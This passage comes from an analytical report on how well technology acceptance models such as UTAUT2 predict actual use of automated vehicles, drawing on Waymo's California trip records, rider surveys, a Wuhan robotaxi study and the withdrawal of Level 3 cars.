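If the researchers take use from ticket records, only the intention answers contain the respondent's answering style, and the correlation will be:

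√0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 0.26

In this example, intention actually explains 9% of the variance in use. The ticket records give a slightly low estimate of 7%, while the questionnaire gives 23%, more than double the true figure.

In UTAUT2, usefulness can affect use only through intention. After allowing for the overlap of usefulness with habit and facilitating conditions, the model implies a correlation of about 0.36 between usefulness and use, but the average that Blut and colleagues report is 0.46. Useful technologies may attract use without any deliberate intention, or the survey answers may share a source of error that the model leaves out. The averages alone can't separate these two explanations.

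Researchers often check for common method bias by testing whether a single factor captures more than half of the variance in all the answers. The L3Pilot items would fail, since one component captured 54.6%. The test is crude because a real general attitude towards the car would produce the same result, and a questionnaire can pass and still contain a good deal of bias. Asking the questions at different times, as the 2012 phone study did, helps more, but it does not remove a respondent's lasting tendency to agree.

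A further problem arises when a single questionnaire covers both intention and use. People can only report use that has already happened, so their present intention cannot have caused it. Jeyaraj found that studies mix up past, current and future use in this way. The Chinese robotaxi survey by Wei and colleagues is unusual among the vehicle studies in including use at all, but it relied on respondents' own reports, so it has the same weakness.

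### Critics of acceptance models, and the replies

Richard Bagozzi, who helped develop the Technology Acceptance Model in the 1980s, became one of its best-known critics. In *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (2007), he objected that researchers had too readily accepted the step from intention to behaviour. People may meet obstacles, have second thoughts, or find it hard to make a plan and stick to it. He also argued that people usually use a technology to reach some further goal, which the models leave out. Someone's goal may be to get to work on time, for instance, and a shuttle is one of several ways to do it. His other criticisms were that the models neglected groups and emotions, and that UTAUT needed too many predictors once its moderators were included.

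Benbasat and Barki made a different criticism in *Quo Vadis, TAM?* (2007). Many studies had confirmed that people use what they find useful, but few researchers had asked what makes a system useful, which designers need to know. The vehicle studies are open to the same criticism. The Trikala results show that usefulness matters, but not whether an operator should improve it with more frequent departures, a longer route or a faster vehicle.

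Blut and colleagues, who include UTAUT's lead author, Venkatesh, agree in principle with calls to stop using the theory in its original form, but argue that it has never been fairly tested because complete replications are lacking. They propose adding compatibility, education, personal innovativeness and the cost of the technology to the model, which then explains 74% of the variance in intention and 47% of the variance in use.

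The argument that UTAUT has not been tested fairly also weakens the case for it. If almost nobody has tested the theory as originally specified, the thousands of studies that cite it are not evidence for it either.

The repair does not resolve Bagozzi's main objection. In the extended model, the path from intention to use is −0.17. Taken literally, this means that among people with the same habits and the same view of how well the technology fits their lives, those who intend to use it more actually use it less, which is not believable. Habit and compatibility each correlate at 0.66 with intention, so the negative sign probably comes from this overlap, as it did for ease of use in the Trikala reanalysis. But the result shows that the theory's central link is not robust to adding one plausible construct, since compatibility alone turned the path negative.

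Jeyaraj, Dwivedi and Venkatesh (UTAUT's lead author) acknowledge in *Intention in Information Systems Adoption and Use* that nothing guarantees people will follow through on an intention, and that intention may not be the best proxy for behaviour. They also note that researchers have treated intention in three incompatible ways: as a cause of use, as a result of earlier use, and as a stand-in for use in studies that do not measure it. Nearly all the vehicle studies treat it as a stand-in.

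Measuring intention is still reasonable when nobody can buy a vehicle, because researchers have no use to measure and a correlation of 0.5 between intention and use is considerably better than nothing. Intention can also show which groups are more open to a technology and which worries go with reluctance. But researchers make a mistake when they treat a factor's effect on intention as its effect on actual use.

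### The rides in Trikala

In Trikala, Madigan and colleagues collected one measure of behaviour, the number of times riders said they had used the shuttle. It correlated with intention at 0.08. With 315 people, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way, so the result is consistent with no link or a weak one.

People who had already ridden several times did not score noticeably higher than people who had ridden once, which is some reason to doubt that the intention answers reflected a settled inclination to ride.

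But it does not test whether intention predicts use, mainly because the rides came before the stated intention. Someone who took a first trip that morning and loved it may intend to ride daily and still have a count of one. The number of past rides also depended on when staff questioned the person. They collected answers on 27 dates between 16 December and 26 February, so a rider questioned before Christmas had had far less time to return than one questioned in February.

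The ride counts also varied too little to be informative, because few people had ridden often. The survey left out residents who never boarded, and including them would have been the clearest test of whether low intention goes with no rides. The intention items were partly about a permanent service, but the rides were on a temporary one.

A proper test of whether intention predicts use would have needed data on rides taken after the questionnaire. The team could not have added such a test later, because it recorded the answers anonymously.

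### Studies that would test the link

The most direct design is a panel survey linked to trip records. Researchers would question residents before a shuttle service opens, ask permission to link their answers to a travel card or app account, and count their trips over the following six months. The analysis would have to include people who never ride, since dropping them would hide most cases in which people intended to ride but didn't. About 200 residents would be enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 to within roughly 0.1, provided that a fair number of them rode. The Stockholm panel followed bus passengers over months but measured their willingness to use the bus instead of their trips.

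The intention questions would need to match what the records count. Jeyaraj and colleagues list dozens of published instruments. Some ask how many times a week a person intends to use a system, or the chances in 100 that they will still be a user. Others ask only whether people intend to use it "in the future", and a few include willingness to recommend the system to others, which is not an intention to use it. Most of the vehicle items are vague. A person who expects to ride a shuttle twice a year can honestly agree with the Trikala item on planning to use a permanent service. A better item would name the fare, the period and the alternative. It could ask, for example, how many of next month's journeys to the station the person expects to make by shuttle instead of on foot at a given fare.

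Offering rides at real fares would also test the effect of price. Researchers could give each participant ten euros to keep or spend, offer a shuttle ride at a randomly drawn fare, and record who buys. Because the fares are random, any difference in purchases between cheap and expensive offers can be attributed to price. Comparing the purchases with a questionnaire from the previous week would show whether people with stronger intentions are more willing to pay. Researchers would have to repeat the offer over several weeks, because a single offer would mostly measure curiosity.

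The use of private automated cars is harder to study, since people are unlikely to buy one for an experiment. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Harb and colleagues instead gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for a week. They reasoned that a chauffeur, like a fully automated car, would free the owner from driving and could run errands without them. The distance travelled by the participants' vehicles rose by 83%. In a later experiment with 43 households in Sacramento, it rose by 60%, and more than half of the increase came from trips with no household member in the car.

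The chauffeur experiments record behaviour, including sending the car out empty, which the UTAUT2 questionnaires do not cover. But a chauffeur has clear limits as a substitute for an automated car. The service was free and brief, so participants had reason to make the most of the week. Because a person drove, the experiments cannot test whether people trust the machine. They also cannot show who would buy such a car, and they imitate full automation rather than Level 3. Researchers could give participants a UTAUT2 questionnaire beforehand, then check whether those who expected the most benefit changed their travel the most.

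Any of these designs should also compare intention with simpler predictors, such as the distance from a person's home to the nearest stop and how they make the journey now. An operator can get both from a map and a short travel survey. If they predicted recorded trips as well as the UTAUT2 questionnaire did, intention would add little to the forecast, no matter how much of the variance in intention the beliefs explained.

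## What has happened where people can use automated vehicles?

Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and for a few years drivers in Germany and parts of the United States could buy a car with a Level 3 system. Robotaxi trips in California have multiplied, although only a minority of Americans would feel comfortable in a robotaxi. In the L3Pilot survey, 28% of European drivers planned to buy a Level 3 car, but carmakers are withdrawing their first such systems. In both cases, where the vehicle works and what it costs seem to matter at least as much as people's general feelings about automation.

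### Recorded trips in California

Companies that carry passengers in driverless cars in California must report their trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission, so these figures do not rely on people's memory. In August 2023 the state fully approved commercial service in San Francisco by Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Cruise stopped operating late that year, so all later growth came from Waymo, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

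In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim counted 13.8 million Waymo trips in California from August 2023 to December 2025. Trips grew by an average of 15% a month. Monthly growth reached 50% in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and dropped its waiting list in San Francisco.

Growth has slowed since then. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in September 2026, the most in any month so far and 50% more than a year earlier, which is equivalent to growth of about 3.4% a month. *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* (Donnelly, 2025) reports that Uber and Lyft together provide 300 to 320 million trips a year in the state, so Waymo's best month was about 6% of their monthly average.

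The 2026 figures also show how much trips depend on the service itself. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months and began returning them at the end of July.

| Period in 2026 | Rides per week in California | Freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| April | 330,000 | Running |
| June | 315,000 | Paused |
| July and August | 288,000 | Paused, then returning gradually |
| September | 357,000 | Returning |

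Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the pause. Summer holidays may have contributed, but people's beliefs about robotaxis are unlikely to have worsened by July and recovered by September. The state's reports can't show what caused the dip, because they include no data on riders' beliefs or on how many different people made the trips.

### Who has ridden and who feels comfortable

Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. While 81% knew that companies offer rides in self-driving cars, only 7% had taken one. The share differs greatly between groups:

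| Group | Had ridden in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Aged 25–44 | 12.8% |
| Aged 65 and over | 1.1% |
| Men | 10.2% |
| Women | 4.1% |
| Graduate degree | 18.1% |
| Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
| Highest-income households | 12.6% |
| Lowest-income households | 3.4% |

About 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, and 16% would feel comfortable sharing one with strangers. The remaining 75% are not all afraid, because the five-point scale included a neutral answer. An older survey asked more directly about refusal, and more than 60% of its 4,631 US adults said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, according to HealthDay. They answered in late 2021, before most of the current services existed.

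Among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, 72% felt comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Only 7% of adults have ridden in one, so people who have ridden and feel comfortable make up about 5% of adults, while those who feel comfortable but have never ridden make up nearly 20%. About four out of five people who would be comfortable riding alone have therefore never been in a self-driving car. About 2% of adults have ridden in one but would not feel comfortable riding alone.

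Los Angeles has had a commercial robotaxi service since 2024. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026. In the previous year, 5% had used a robotaxi and 28% had used a ride-hailing service with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft. Younger residents and those with a degree were more likely to have used a robotaxi, even after the analysis adjusted for other characteristics such as income.

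Only 9% of the Los Angeles respondents considered robotaxis safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Only 12% said the same of Uber and Lyft, yet more than twice as many people had used those services as had used robotaxis. People evidently ride in vehicles that they do not rate as safe, perhaps because they compare a ride with the alternatives and not with an ideal of safety.

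About 23% of residents considered robotaxis safe from harassment and crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Most of the difference comes from women, 21% of whom rated robotaxis as safe, compared with 13% for ride-hailing with a driver. Among men, the figures were 25% and 23%. The usual UTAUT2 items on usefulness would not capture this advantage, since they cover daily life and travel in general.

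The published Los Angeles results do not cover willingness to ride or opposition to the service. A poll of 1,077 San Francisco voters, reported by Mass Transit, comes closer. In that poll, 42% said self-driving cars were "a good thing", 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. Among progressives, 30% were negative, compared with 10% of moderates. Jeffrey Tumlin, formerly the city's transport chief, attributes progressives' scepticism to a broader suspicion of technology that could replace workers. Someone can oppose robotaxis for that reason and still expect them to be useful, easy to use and fun.

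Opinion is also more favourable where Waymo operates. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, by Kothari, describes a poll of more than 3,000 US consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Waymo did not choose its cities at random, so residents may have differed before the cars arrived. Even within these areas, 70% of parents would not let their children ride.

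Survey results can also differ widely on how many people have ridden in automated vehicles in cities with a service. Kadence cites a survey in which more than a third of respondents in such cities had ridden, about seven times the share in Los Angeles County. The choice of cities may explain some of the gap, but a survey panel that attracts people interested in technology could also produce it.

### How trips can grow while most people stay wary

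The number of trips is the number of people who can use the service, multiplied by the share of them who ride and by the trips each rider takes. Reluctant people affect only the share. Suppose a city has a million adults, 750,000 of whom would never get into a robotaxi. Of the other 250,000, only 50,000 live in the service area, and they ride twice a month, which makes 100,000 monthly trips. If the company then covers the whole city and all 250,000 willing people ride four times a month, trips rise tenfold to a million without anyone changing their mind.

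Some people do ride often. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* that in June 2026 Waymo began inviting its most frequent customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to subscribe for $29.99 a month. Subscribers get priority matching with cars, free cancellations and 10% in loyalty credits. They would need to spend about $300 a month to recover the fee through credits alone.

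The average rider is probably much less devoted. Lorinc reports that Waymo has about a tenth of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco and about 5% in Los Angeles County. If the 5% refers to trips, Los Angeles robotaxis make about 5 trips for every 95 by cars with drivers. The county survey found about 18 robotaxi users for every 100 users of the conventional services, so the average robotaxi user took about 30% as many robotaxi trips as the average Uber or Lyft user took with those companies. This estimate is rough because it combines two sources and ignores visitors. It suggests that a small group rides regularly, many people ride occasionally, and new riders account for much of the growth.

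Waymo had more than 900 cars in Los Angeles in September 2026, covering a little over 310 km² (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Los Angeles County is more than 10,000 km², so a county-wide survey includes many residents who could not have hailed a robotaxi from home. The share of users inside the service area must be higher than 5%.

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo gradually opened its service there. People on a waiting list clearly intend to use the service but have not yet taken a trip. The following month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 km²) of coverage in California, Nashville and Orlando within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Few information campaigns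 could increase the number of potential riders that fast.

Robotaxi demand also varies by place within the service area. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* finds that observed demand from September 2023 to August 2024 was higher where streets were more walkable, jobs were denser and land uses were more mixed. Planners can measure all three without surveying people's attitudes.

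The evidence on fares and waiting times is more limited. Batur and Pendyala think wealthy households use the services more because of both current prices and the concentration of services in high-income urban areas, but their survey cannot separate the two effects. Waymo's decision to sell priority matching suggests that frequent riders care about waiting times. Abdelhalim reports that cars averaged about 18 minutes between trips at the end of 2025, but this measures how busy the cars were, not how long passengers waited.

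### Wuhan, where fares were low

Fares are easier to study in Wuhan, where the Chinese technology company Baidu charged roughly a third of normal taxi rates for its robotaxis. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) surveyed people there about the service. The researchers collected 221 responses at more than 40 robotaxi pick-up and drop-off points in October 2024 and another 211 online in March 2025. They kept 336 after removing those completed in under seven minutes.

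Cai and Wang describe these respondents as actual users, but only 60% had ridden in a robotaxi. Comparing riders with non-riders could have been useful, but the published results do not separate the two groups. The 60% figure also does not show what share of people in Wuhan ride robotaxis, because the researchers sought out many respondents at robotaxi stops.

The researchers showed each respondent ten journeys of 4 to 18 km, with times and prices taken from real services, and asked them to rank robotaxi, taxi or ride-hailing, public transport and private car. They measured "adoption" as the number of journeys for which the respondent ranked the robotaxi first, and did not record actual trips either. About half of the respondents ranked it first for at least five of the ten journeys.

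In the published example, a 4.7 km journey cost 10.42 yuan by robotaxi and 12 yuan by taxi, a 13% discount. Respondents in that example were not offered the very low fares the service was known for. Unlike most intention items, the measure specifies the alternatives and their prices, but it still records a stated choice.

Cai and Wang then used factor analysis to group the answers to 25 statements together with characteristics such as age and car ownership. This gave six constructs, which only partly resemble those of UTAUT2:

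- *Trust and policy support* combined safety, reliability and support for government promotion with enjoyment of the technology.
- *Performance* covered punctuality, speed, waiting time and affordability.
- *Behavioural intention* combined plans to use robotaxis with the influence of friends and family.
- *Cost sensitivity* rested mainly on whether people would keep using robotaxis often if fares matched or slightly exceeded taxi fares.
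- *Lifestyle* covered car ownership, driving experience and age.
- *Education* was mostly the respondent's level of education.

In the structural equation model, cost sensitivity had the largest path to adoption (0.79), followed by intention (0.29). Cai and Wang conclude that these two factors matter most and recommend generous fare subsidies, but the estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. The t-values (each estimate divided by its standard error) are 0.44 and 0.42, and researchers usually look for about 2. Both paths could easily be zero or negative, even though the model fits well overall.

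The name "cost sensitivity" is also misleading, because people score high on it if they would keep riding at higher fares, which makes them less sensitive to cost. If the path were real, it would mean that people who are committed to robotaxis choose them more often, and that would do little to justify subsidies.

The simple answers are more informative. About 80% were willing to try a robotaxi and 59% planned to use one regularly, but 36% would keep riding often if it cost as much as a taxi, and 34% would not. Wei and colleagues warned that Chinese riders might leave once the discounts ended, and these figures suggest many would at least ride less.

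The Wuhan answers also give some evidence on whether people distinguish one belief from another. Six factors together explained 36.8% of the variance, whereas a single component explained 54.6% in the L3Pilot survey. People may answer less uniformly about a service they have used or seen on their streets. But the Wuhan percentage may also be lower because the analysis included personal characteristics, which correlate weakly with opinions, and used a method that counts only the variance items share. Social influence still merged with intention, and enjoyment with trust.

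### What became of Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz sold the best-known Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany from 2022. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2023) gave the company the state's first permit to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public. Drive Pilot was far more limited than the car described to L3Pilot respondents. The table's details of Drive Pilot come from 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, and from WardsAuto.

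| | Car in the L3Pilot survey | Drive Pilot as sold |
|---|---|---|
| Where it drives itself | Motorways, traffic jams, urban traffic, parking | Congested, mapped motorways in daylight and good weather |
| Price | Not stated | €5,000–9,000 in Germany; $2,500 a year in the US |
| Models | Not specified | S-Class and EQS, both luxury cars |

The American version worked only up to 40 mph, and only in California and Nevada. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit in Germany from 60 to 95 km/h. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, too few customers found even the faster version attractive, given the many restrictions and the need to take over driving within seconds.

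Figures on take-up are scarce. Fortune (2024) found from state records that Mercedes-Benz had put 65 automated cars on sale in California by 11 April 2024 and had sold one. The count was made only months after the American launch and covers one state, so it is weak evidence of eventual demand.

The manufacturers' later decisions are stronger evidence. Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class in January 2026 and from the revised EQS. In November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the system had been of limited practical use and said the company planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is ending its Level 3 option with this year's update of the 7 Series, and that its research chief did not see enough demand to make the technology profitable. Stellantis, which owns Fiat and Peugeot, shelved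 its system in 2025 before putting it on sale. Other carmakers still plan Level 3 systems, but S&P Global expects these systems to remain a small, slow-growing niche until 2030.

Weak demand was one of several reasons. Manufacturers are liable while a Level 3 system is driving, the sensors are expensive, and each country or American state has its own approval process. A system that is legal on few roads is also less useful to buyers, so it is hard to separate the effects of regulation and demand.

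Mercedes-Benz now offers an advanced Level 2 system that works in cities as well as on motorways but requires the driver to watch the road. Buyers get help on far more of their journeys while remaining responsible. Many survey respondents had wanted to stay engaged in driving, which suggested that drivers might accept this trade.

The 28% who planned to buy a Level 3 car may have been sincere, despite what happened to these systems. Nobody has offered them the car they rated, and most could not have afforded an S-Class. But a manufacturer that had used the 28% as a sales forecast would have been badly wrong. Even drivers' reactions to the real product were a poor guide to the market. The 30 drivers who tried Drive Pilot on a German motorway were keen to use it afterwards, but nobody had asked them to pay thousands of euros for it.

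### How UTAUT2's predictions fare

UTAUT2 has been most clearly right about facilitating conditions. It predicts that practical circumstances affect use directly, whatever a person intends, and trips in California did depend on waiting lists, freeway access and the size of the service area. In earlier surveys about Level 3 cars, this construct had almost no effect on intention, but the survey items did not cover whether a vehicle would be available.

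The form of the model's equation for use is wrong for this case, however. It adds the contributions of intention and facilitating conditions, so a strong enough intention could make up for having no service. In reality, someone outside the service area makes no trips from home, however keen they are. Access works more like a switch:

Use = A × (γ₁BI + γ₂FC + γ₃HT) + error

A is 1 for people who can hail a car and 0 for everyone else. People without access also have no error term, because their use is always zero. Analyzing the two groups together hides much of the link between intention and use. Suppose intention and use correlate at 0.5 among people with access, and the average number of trips in that group equals the standard deviation. If half the respondents have no access, and access is unrelated to intention, the correlation in the whole sample falls to about 0.29. Researchers studying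 robotaxi use should therefore record where people live and travel before they attribute a weak result to intention.

The evidence also fits the direction of the effects that UTAUT2 predicts for price value and performance expectancy. Drive Pilot was expensive and seldom useful, and it failed. Many Wuhan respondents would ride less at taxi fares. Neither case provides a coefficient, because nobody measured the beliefs of the people who declined to buy or ride. But the record of Level 3 cars does show that vehicle studies miss a relevant factor when they leave out price value.

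Some evidence suggests that social influence encourages people to take a first ride. ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis* describes an early J.D. Power study in which 37% attributed their interest in riding to a recommendation from a friend or colleague and 40% to curiosity. Practical reasons such as avoiding parking (22%) were less common. Curiosity fits the model's emphasis on enjoyment.

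Regular riders may value other things. Interviewees in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* mentioned consistent ride quality, clear routes and prices, and a feeling of control and ownership. The feeling of control is surprising, since researchers often expect people to feel less in control in an automated car. Passengers may feel more in charge of the trip than in an ordinary taxi because they have no driver to deal with.

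The large differences by age and gender are harder to interpret. UTAUT2 has no direct path from either to use, and in vehicle surveys they explain almost nothing more once beliefs are known. Yet adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65. This does not contradict the model if older people expect less benefit, live outside the service areas or rarely use ride-hailing. The American surveys could have tested this by asking the same people about their beliefs and whether a service was available to them.

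The published records also cannot be used to test whether habit takes over from intention, or whether enjoyment fades. Three years of rising trips could come from loyal riders, or from a steady supply of newcomers who try the service a few times and stop. Waymo could distinguish these cases from its customer accounts by counting how many people who first rode in a given month were still riding a year later.
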